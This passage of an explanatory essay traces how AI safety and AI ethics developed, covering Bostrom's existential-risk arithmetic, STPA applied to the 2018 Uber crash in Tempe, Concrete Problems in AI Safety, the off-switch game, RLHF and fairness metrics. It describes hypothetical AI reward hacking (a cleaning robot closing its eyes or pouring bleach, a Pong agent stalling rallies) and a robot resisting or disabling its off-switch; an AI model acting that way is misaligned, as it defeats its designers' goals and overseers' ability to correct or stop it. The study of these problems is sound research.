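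Bostrom had been writing about human extinction since *Existential Risks* (2002), which listed threats including nuclear war and a badly programmed superintelligence. He argued that people can't manage these risks by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the error.

AI ethicists can study discrimination from documented cases, but nobody can study human extinction that way. This helps to explain why AI safety gave so much weight to arguments about future machines.

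Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, added a calculation. Suppose the Earth remains habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that some project lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻² and a millionth is 10⁻⁶, so the reduction is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. The expected gain is:

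10¹⁶ future lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

So a reduction in extinction risk too small for anyone to detect is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. Bostrom gives much larger totals for a future in which people settle space or live as software, but the conclusion does not depend on them.

Suppose a donor can fund only one of two projects. The first will certainly save a million people from a disease. The second is research that might slightly lower the risk of extinction. By Bostrom's count of 10¹⁶ future lives, the research is the better choice if it lowers the risk by more than one in ten billion, because 10⁶ divided by 10¹⁶ is 10⁻¹⁰. A donor who accepts this calculation can choose the disease project only if she is almost certain that the research will achieve nothing, or that it will do harm.

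Someone who counts documented harms would rank the projects in the opposite order. She can check how many people the first project saved, or how many qualified women the hiring model turned down, and those women may have a claim against the company. Nobody can identify the people the research helped, and no experiment could show whether it lowered the risk by one in ten billion or raised it by as much. She might care about future people as much as Bostrom does and still refuse to act on an estimate that nobody can check.

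The calculation also counts a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death, which many philosophers dispute. Anyone who accepts both the calculation and the estimate of the risk will find it very hard to prioritize a present harm, however well documented.

### How rationalists and effective altruists took up the cause

The transhumanists were the first community to take an interest. The institute came out of their mailing lists and sponsored their TransVision conference in 2004 and 2005.

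The rationalist community, a network of people who want to reason better, formed between 2006 and 2009 around Yudkowsky's essays on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. He wrote the essays partly to recruit people. In April 2003 he had told a mailing list that the institute needed bright programmers and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talent, and MIRI describes the essays as part of his work to build the field. Many readers therefore learned about AI risk from the same person who was teaching them how to weigh evidence. Their agreement with him supports the argument less strongly than agreement among people who had reached it independently.

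Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and estimates of expected benefit to decide how to do the most good, came to the cause later. Its early members were known mainly for giving to charities that fight poverty and disease in poor countries. Some were unimpressed by the institute. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of it in 2012 and advised against donating. The foundation he later led nevertheless became one of the institute's main funders. The institute and the movement grew closer under Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the institute from 2011 to 2015.

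Effective altruists already compared causes by how much good an extra donation would do, so once they counted future people equally, they could include Bostrom's calculation in the comparison. The view that improving the far future is a key moral priority later became known as *longtermism*. *The case for reducing existential risks*, from the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that civilisation's first priority should be to survive, because a civilisation that survives can still solve its other problems. By the time effective altruists reached this view, AI safety already had an institute, a forum and the outline of its main argument. They mainly contributed money, recruits and a reason to rank AI safety above other good causes.

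Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres place transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism in a single lineage, which they call TESCREAL. These movements are historically connected by both people and ideas. That connection is also a reason to check forecasts of the Singularity, since people who long for it may be too quick to believe it is near.

But the argument requires much less than its founders believed. Someone who finds it absurd to hope that people will live forever or merge with machines can still accept all four premises. People can also want to prevent extinction without being longtermists. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, Bostrom's reduction in risk of one in a hundred million is worth 80 lives instead of a hundred million, but a reduction of a full percentage point is worth 80 million. Longtermism is necessary only when the reduction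 in risk is tiny. MIRI now calls human extinction the default outcome if companies build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved the alignment problem. If the risk is that high, protecting the people alive today is enough reason to act.

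## What the two fields took from safety engineering, and what they left

Safety engineering could have given both fields a method. Engineers had been studying how software can hurt people since at least the 1980s, when a hospital radiation machine called the Therac-25 killed and injured several patients. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) says that people were so confident in the machine's design that they ignored or discounted the incidents. Both fields borrowed from safety engineering, but neither took its central idea that safety depends on everyone who controls a machine as well as on the machine.

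### Hazards, reliability and redundancy

An *accident* is an event that causes a loss people want to avoid, such as a death. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to an accident if conditions are bad enough. An open lift door with no lift behind it is a hazard, and someone falling down the shaft is an accident. Engineers concentrate on hazards because they can design a door that stays shut but can't control who walks past it.

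*Reliability* means that a part does what its specification says. A motor that opens the lift door every time someone presses the button is reliable, but it is dangerous if the specification allows the door to open when the lift isn't there.

*Redundancy* means having more than one safeguard against the same hazard, so that one failure does not cause an accident. A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. In some industries, a company cannot start operating until a regulator accepts its safety case.

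Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a theory of accidents that distinguishes safety from reliability. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from her book *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. One lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

Leveson thinks accidents happen when nothing enforces the limits on what a system may do. Software, pilots, managers and regulators can all enforce these limits, and she calls them controllers. A controller needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. Accidents often happen because that model is wrong. Investigators often look instead for a chain of events that leads back to a broken part or a careless operator, and she thinks they miss much of what could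 prevent the next accident.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

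The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before classifying her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. Uber's engineers had not designed it to handle pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

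With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that the car would hit her. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. By then, the car could no longer avoid her within Uber's braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. An alarm sounded. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

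The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

### A hazard analysis of the crash

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is meant to find hazards before anyone gets hurt. The NTSB did not use it, but the agency's findings are detailed enough to show how it works.

The analyst first lists the *losses* to prevent, here the death or injury of anyone on the road, and then the *hazards*. One hazard is that the car is heading towards a person and nothing is about to stop it or steer it away. The analyst turns this into a constraint on the whole system: whenever someone may enter the car's path, something must be ready to act in time.

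The third step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. The software controlled the car, and the operator supervised the software. Uber's managers supervised the operator and decided how to run the tests. Arizona and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, could set conditions for Uber.

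The analyst then looks for *unsafe control actions*. A controller can do something dangerous, fail to do something necessary, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or carry on too long. Tempe had examples at every level:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Did not brake in time | It kept discarding the woman's earlier positions, and Uber had built in a one-second delay |
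| Operator | Did not take over | She was looking down, and no alert sounded when the software detected the emergency |
| Uber's managers | Switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during tests | Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems |
| Uber's managers | Took the second operator out of the car | A new tablet simplified the work, and Uber could run more cars |
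| Arizona | Let the tests go ahead without reviewing a safety plan | It had no application process for them |
| NHTSA | Did not require or evaluate safety reports from developers | Its policy was voluntary |

The last step is to work out *causal scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. The most instructive scenario is the operator's distraction. Research on automation consistently finds that people are bad at watching for a machine's failures, and worse when failures are rare. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. Every uneventful trip gave her less reason to watch the road, so making the car more reliable could have made it less safe.

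A camera in each of Uber's test cars filmed the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phones. They retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The division running the tests had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also did that job, despite having no experience in safety management.

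Uber also knew about jaywalking. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, but it had not designed the software to anticipate them. This fits Leveson's claim, which Dobbe quotes, that nearly all serious accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

Other safeguards might have saved the woman. In Volvo's simulations, the car's own emergency braking avoided her in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

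The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Leveson would probably emphasize Uber more, since another of her lessons is that operator error is a product of the environment. But the right control structure is much easier to draw after a crash than before one, so the case shows what analysts look for when they use STPA, but not how often they would find it in time.

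### Looking for a bad objective or an unfair one

A safety researcher looking for a badly specified objective would point to the braking rules. Uber had accepted less protection in real emergencies to reduce false alarms. It had also left out a goal that most drivers would consider obvious, which is to slow down even when they can't avoid hitting someone.

The search might also turn up the bonus the operator received for the last quarter of 2017. Uber awarded these bonuses for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of her driving before the crash.

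But a better objective would not have been enough. For most of the 5.6 seconds, the software predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's path, so even a car designed to put her life above everything else would have kept going. The researcher would also have no particular reason to ask about the second operator or Arizona's rules.

A researcher looking for group disparities would compare how well the system detected different pedestrians, for example by skin colour. One death cannot show a disparity, and a test with people on crosswalks might not have shown one either. Such a test would also have missed that the software did not account for people crossing elsewhere.

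People who cross outside crosswalks are not a random sample of the public, though. The woman who died had no home address. The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet away in one direction and 2,700 feet in the other, and a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath. A researcher who treated people crossing mid-block as a group would have found the flaw, but would first have needed a reason to choose that group. Hazard analysis provides one because it starts with the ways a person could end up in front of the car.

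Besides disparities, many AI ethicists would ask who had agreed to let Uber test a prototype on people in Tempe. Arizona's governor had allowed such tests by executive order. After the crash, the city replaced the brick path with rocks and added more signs telling pedestrians not to cross.

### Attempts to bring the discipline into AI

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, made an early attempt in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error. Varshney argued that this is not enough when mistakes can do serious harm, partly because the training data may not resemble the cases the model meets later. He defined safety as reducing both the risk of harmful outcomes and the uncertainty about them, and adapted four strategies from engineering:

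- *inherently safe design*, such as a model that people can interpret
- *safety reserves*, which build in a margin by training for more than average accuracy
- *safe failure*, in which the model passes difficult cases to a person
- *procedural safeguards*, such as open data and a well-designed user interface

Tempe shows the limits of safe failure, because Uber's car was supposed to pass its difficult cases to the operator.

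Dobbe widened the analysis to the institutions around a model. He objects that AI safety research, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, concentrates on the model and its reward function. But AI ethicists would recognise his most striking example as theirs. Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a system that classified people by risk. Many fell deeply into debt and some lost their homes.

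Dobbe describes this as a failure of control. The authorities acted on illegitimate inputs, had no model of what an accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguards to limit the damage. If they had counted ruined families as a loss, they could have derived a constraint, such as a requirement to give families a proper chance to contest the accusation.

Dobbe admits that flexible AI systems make this kind of modelling hard. He also warns that safety methods can impose power relationships, and wants the people at risk to have a say in the design. Their say matters at the first step of STPA, when the losses to prevent are listed, because an agency that lists only money lost to fraud will design controls that protect money.

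Two later works continue the argument. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, welcomes that report's mention of system safety but objects to the technical understanding of safety that still dominates the discussion. In a criticism that applies to both fields, Kroll and colleagues argue that a model's scores on tests of fairness, bias, safety or alignment describe one component of a system. Good scores are necessary, but they cannot establish that the whole system is safe. Kroll and colleagues would rather see companies appoint senior safety staff and reward "curmudgeons" who keep finding problems.

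They also reject questions about risk from hypothetical future AI, and I. J. Good's successors would find that hard to accept. Controllers couldn't observe a machine that concealed what it was doing, and they couldn't act on one that resisted being switched off. Uber's Volvo did neither, which is a good reason to doubt that existing methods would be enough for such a machine, but it doesn't show that nobody will build one. AI safety researchers still have reason to learn from the Tempe crash, since the people supervising a far more capable system might also work for a company that wants to save money on supervision.

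Safety engineering's attitude to blame is the awkward part for AI ethics. Leveson's last lesson is that blame is the enemy of safety, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. But AI ethicists want to know who is responsible for a harm. Dobbe suggests a "just culture", in which staff can report problems without fear and an organisation agrees in advance how it will judge misconduct. This could help a company learn, but it offers less to a bereaved family that wants to hold the company responsible.

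The research that draws most clearly on safety engineering may belong to neither AI safety nor AI ethics. Andrus and colleagues describe a separate area of research on robots and vehicles that work around people. It focuses mainly on accidents and adopted some of aerospace's practices in mathematical verification and physical redundancy.

### Does AI safety extend ordinary safety work?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that AI safety research is a natural extension of older work on technological safety, and that describing it mainly as a response to existential risk puts off people who could contribute.

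Their evidence is a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers. They searched two research databases for papers on AI that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and ended the search on 1 November 2023. They found more papers by following citations from 11 influential works. From 2,783 candidates, they kept those that focused on AI, gave safety as a motivation and had lessons beyond one narrow application.

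They sorted the papers into eight types of risk, listed here from most to least frequent:

1. Noise and outliers in the data
2. Lack of monitoring
3. Misspecified systems
4. Lack of control over what a system does
5. Unsafe exploration, where a system learns by trying dangerous actions
6. Adversarial attacks, where someone manipulates a system's inputs or training data
7. Conditions that change over time
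8. Undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction

The few papers directly about existential risk belong to the last group. This is good evidence that a large body of peer-reviewed work on safe AI deals with ordinary failures of current systems.

The review is weaker evidence about AI safety as a whole. "Robust" is a standard statistical term for methods that cope with messy data, so a search for it will return many papers on noise and outliers. The review also leaves out most preprints and all discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the work on extinction took place. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps and call their findings "valuable but not exhaustive".

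The claim that AI safety extends older safety work also rests on similarities between the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, for example, that making a model robust is like making an aircraft reliable. That similarity doesn't show that AI researchers learned from aviation, and Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky did not start from safety engineering. Leveson would add that reliability is not the same as safety. A model that handles noisy data well is a more reliable component, but Uber's managers could have put one in the Volvo and still sent the car out with a single distracted operator.

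A better test of the claim would be to count how often AI safety researchers cite safety engineers such as Leveson, on the forums as well as in journals, and to check whether they use hazard analysis or only borrow its vocabulary.

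## How AI safety became a machine-learning research programme, 2014 to 2017

Machine-learning researchers could do little with the argument about human extinction, because they publish algorithms, proofs and experiments, and nobody could experiment on a superintelligence. By 2017 they could publish AI safety research based on experiments, such as teaching a simulated robot to do backflips.

### From a book to a research agenda

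Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached readers well beyond philosophy. In August 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Some computer scientists were critical, including Ernest Davis, who reviewed the book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Amodei, Olah and colleagues cited Davis in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) when they wrote that talk of extreme scenarios can become speculative and imprecise.

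In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on existential risk, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence. The conference led to an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, with a research agenda attached. People could sign the letter whatever their views on superintelligence, and more than 8,000 did, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020).

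Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. One grant supported Paul Christiano, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and later led the work on learning from human preferences. In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in August 2016 under Stuart Russell. The center and the institute both helped fund his group's work on games between a human and a robot.

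The institute held another conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California, which produced a list of 23 principles. One is that any autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should provide an explanation that a competent person can check. Another is that AI systems that improve themselves should be under strict controls. Several thousand researchers signed this list too. Agreeing that both concerns matter was easy because the list did not specify how to divide money or attention between them. It did include a principle that efforts against each risk should be in proportion to its expected impact, but anyone who accepted Bostrom's calculation would read that as a reason to put preventing extinction first.

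### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Three of the six researchers behind *Concrete Problems* worked at Google Brain, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The designer may have specified the wrong objective. Or the objective may be right but too expensive to check often, or the system may learn badly from poor data or risky experiments. Amodei and colleagues divided these failures into five problems and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot:

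- *Negative side effects.* A robot that gets a reward for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, because the reward does not mention vases. Its designers can add a penalty for vases, but they can't list everything it might break.
- *Reward hacking.* If the robot gets a reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it gets a reward for using cleaning supplies, it can pour bleach down the drain.
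- *Scalable oversight.* The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a phone that somebody dropped. It can ask people whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every object.
- *Safe exploration.* The robot should try out different ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift.* A robot trained on factory floors may use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or wash an office pet with soap.

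"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) shows how an informal worry about side effects became a research topic. It discusses possible solutions, each with a specific flaw that other researchers can try to fix. A robot penalised for every change from a room's original state would also try to stop people from changing anything. Researchers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

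Amodei and colleagues also suggested experiments. In one, an agent has to move a block past randomly placed vases that nobody has told it to avoid. In another, a speech recogniser has to estimate how reliable its transcripts of noisy or accented speech are. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small simulated environments. Two standard learning algorithms did well on the reward they could observe but failed the tests in which that reward left out something the designers wanted, because neither had a mechanism for handling the omission.

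### A reward that only the human knows

Side effects and reward hacking both happen because somebody wrote down the wrong reward. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quoted Wiener's warning that we should be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we want, and proposed not giving the machine a specific purpose.

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an existing technique, a machine watches someone and infers the reward they are pursuing. But a robot that watches its owner make coffee should learn to make coffee for her, rather than to seek coffee for itself. The technique also assumes that she acts as efficiently as she can, whereas a good teacher slows down and shows the robot where she keeps the spare beans.

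In the cooperative version, the human and the robot play a game in which they receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, their actions, and a number, θ, that describes what the human values. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ and updates those probabilities by watching her.

In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02, but the robot concludes that she mainly wants staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, they are worth 1.00, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.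 Both do better when she teaches and the robot learns, so neither behaviour has to be programmed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in simulation with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. But the full game is hard to solve. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the complexity of solving it by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

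The game has only one human, which for the hiring model would presumably be the company. A system that learned the company's wishes perfectly would count as aligned even if those wishes were unfair to applicants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups of people with competing goals as an interesting extension, whereas an AI ethicist would probably have started with such groups.

### The off-switch game

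Omohundro had argued that a robot with almost any goal would resist being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used the same approach to work out when a robot would let itself be switched off.

The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means telling the human its plan and waiting while she either allows it or switches the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct, but the robot knows only the probabilities. The expected values are:

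- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident or the human makes more mistakes. The last column below is for a human who is equally likely to make a mistake whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who is always right | Human error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
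|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

It is sometimes sensible for a robot to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But the robot relies on its own estimate of the probabilities, so when it is 99 per cent sure and wrong, it makes the same calculation as it would if it were right, even though that is when people most need to stop it.

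Deferring is certain to be best only under several assumptions:

- The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human.
- The robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.
- The human knows which it is and chooses accordingly.
- Waiting costs nothing.
- The robot has no other way to find out what the action is worth.

Without the last assumption, a robot might disable its switch, find out the answer for itself and then decide. Two of the other assumptions would not have held for Uber's car in Tempe, because its operator was not watching the road and the car predicted the crash only 1.2 seconds before impact.

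Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports their main point. It finds that when a person's choices are imperfect, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

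The off-switch game partly answers Omohundro. It shows that a capable machine need not resist being switched off, provided someone can build one whose goal is whatever the human wants. But someone still has to give the machine that goal, and Bostrom argued that people don't know how to give a machine the right goal.

### Learning from human preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed a simpler method that worked on larger problems. They describe it as a special case of the cooperative game in which the human can only say which of two things she prefers. Three processes run at the same time:

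1. The agent acts, and training pushes it towards behaviour that a second neural network, the *reward model*, scores highly.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. Training adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the person's choices.

If the reward model gives the clips total scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is:

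P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

For scores of 2 and 1, this is about 73 per cent. If the person picks the second clip, training raises its score relative to the first.

The researchers used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which it was unclear how to write a reward. On a set of standard robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. About 5,000 comparisons took five hours, which would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage.

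Training agents on human feedback did not end reward hacking. In one test, Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a program that preferred whichever clip had the higher true reward. When the program gave all its feedback at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent learns.

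Safety researchers had developed the method to communicate human goals to machines, but it also improved OpenAI's products. OpenAI later applied it to language models, with people comparing pieces of text instead of clips. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers significantly preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the earlier GPT-3. OpenAI offered InstructGPT to developers through its commercial service and trained ChatGPT in a similar way.

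The "human preferences" came from a small group. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) draws attention to the 40 labellers whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI, trained, and gave detailed instructions. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the training data almost as well as those of labellers in it (69.6 per cent correct, against 72.4 per cent), so the preferences were not just personal quirks. But the comparison only covered labellers, so the result is little evidence of what users, or anyone else the model affected, would have chosen.

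### What the translation gained and lost

Researchers could now work on safety without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. They contrasted their experiments with the more philosophical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and expected the experiments to help with both short-term and long-term risks. The same paper could be useful to a sceptic who wanted to improve a speech recogniser and to someone who wanted a first step towards controlling a superintelligence.

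"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" supported research on fairness but listed it, with privacy and security, as a related problem outside its subject. It cited a paper on discrimination in hiring by algorithm. Yet the hiring model could easily fit its definition of an accident, since the model's designers wanted good employees and got a system that turned some of them away. The boundary between the fields was therefore partly a decision about what to cover.

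"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines accidents by what the designer intended, so its definition leaves out harms that the designer foresaw and accepted. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the people at risk had any say.

In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) objected that researchers treated superintelligence as a technical challenge rather than a political one. He imagined an economy in which engineers have solved alignment but firms still compete to grow as fast as possible. Firms that paid the least in wages and dividends would outgrow the rest, until even their owners stopped benefiting. The thought experiment shows that a machine can do what its owner wants and still contribute to a disaster, but it can't show that this is likely, because Pueyo assumes that governments do almost nothing to restrain the firms.

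### Raji and Dobbe's real cases

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for three of the five problems in systems that companies had used.

They chose the Tempe crash and a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida as examples for safe exploration, because the companies behind both cars were using public roads to improve their software. The Tesla's software did not distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky. The driver had a working off switch and could have taken control at any moment, but he relied on the automation and did nothing.

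Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is Netflix, which held a contest to improve its recommendations and was sued for exposing customers' private records. Netflix stood to gain from the contest while its customers bore the risk, and Raji and Dobbe argue that such conflicts of interest differ from a designer's oversight. They also count harm done while building a system, such as low pay for the people who label disturbing material.

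For scalable oversight, they describe a cancer centre in Houston that spent $62 million over five years on a treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The programme closed before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

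Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety researchers should study mistakes in everyday engineering, draw their research problems from real cases, and give people affected by a system a meaningful way to object.

Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They write that the NTSB declared Uber's inadequate safety culture the official cause of the Tempe crash, but the agency listed it only as a contributing factor. Watson's failure to adapt also closely resembles distributional shift, one of the two problems they did not examine.

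The best defence of *Concrete Problems* is that it never claimed to cover everything that makes a system safe. Amodei and colleagues wrote that good methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought by designers. Technical improvements also matter in Raji and Dobbe's own cases, because a Tesla that had recognised the lorry would not have needed an alert driver. Researchers who derive every problem from past failures will be late to notice a new kind of failure, which is a serious weakness if that failure might be irreversible. The field has also broadened since 2016. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues extended safety to monitoring and systemic effects.

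This defends the paper better than it defends the research programme that followed. Kroll and colleagues object to treating safety as a set of problems that better technology can solve, because safety needs continual maintenance and repair. Amodei and colleagues could reasonably leave that work to others. But if a company hires only people trained on Amodei and colleagues' five problems, it may have nobody whose job is to check that the driver is watching the road.

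## How AI ethics became a research field on fairness and accountability, 2012 to 2018

While AI safety researchers were looking for a version of their problem that they could experiment on, other computer scientists were doing the same with discrimination. Friedman and Nissenbaum had explained in 1996 where bias in software comes from, but not how to measure it. By 2018 researchers had several measures of bias, a proof that the main ones conflict, and their own conference for debating them.

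### Treating similar people similarly

In 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an advertising network was collecting data on visitors to a credit card company's website, such as their approximate income and where they shopped. The network sorted people into 66 groups, which the company used to decide which cards to show each visitor first. Steering minorities towards worse credit is illegal in the United States, but a company could do so without recording anyone's race, because other data can reveal it.

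Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which they presented at a conference in 2012, used this case to introduce a definition of fairness. A system is fair if it treats similar people similarly. To make this exact, they assume a *similarity metric*, d, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for how much two people differ for the task in question. The system, M, gives each person a probability of each outcome. For any two people x and y, it must satisfy:

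D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two job applicants differ by 0.1 on the metric, the hiring model may give one a 60 per cent chance of an interview and the other 50 per cent, but not 40 per cent. Many models will satisfy the rule, and the company can choose the one that suits it best.

Dwork and colleagues compared this with *statistical parity*, which requires a system to select the same proportion of each group. They thought parity alone was not enough. A company could invite equal shares of men and women to interview but deliberately pick the least qualified women, then use their poor interviews as a reason to hire men. Their own rule prevents this, because a well-qualified woman must have about the same chance of an interview as a similarly qualified man.

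Nobody has such a metric for job applicants. Someone would have to decide, for example, how far a two-year career break separates two otherwise identical candidates, and the employer and a rejected applicant may disagree about that. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that justifying the metric was one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it, and wanted it to be public so that people could dispute it. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) later reduced the burden. Its method still requires someone to judge how similar people are, but it needs only a small random sample of these judgements. In return, it protects similar subpopulations rather than every pair of individuals.

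### A workshop and a law review article

Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers behind the similarity rule, and Solon Barocas organised a workshop at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in Montreal on 12 December 2014. They called it Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML. Their announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, presents the workshop as a response to a White House report on big data from earlier that year. The report warned that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody meant them to, and called for more technical expertise to prevent this. The organisers asked researchers which formal fairness properties were meaningful and how to test whether an existing system complied with a policy.

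The mathematician Cathy O'Neil attended the workshop and was delighted to find lawyers, computer scientists and policy people in the same room. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (mathbabe, 2014), she recalled that when she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, nobody else was thinking about them, as far as she knew. Dwork and colleagues were already working on them, and Dean and colleagues trace the interest to data-mining researchers in the previous decade. Her impression suggests that people interested in these questions had little contact with one another before the workshop.

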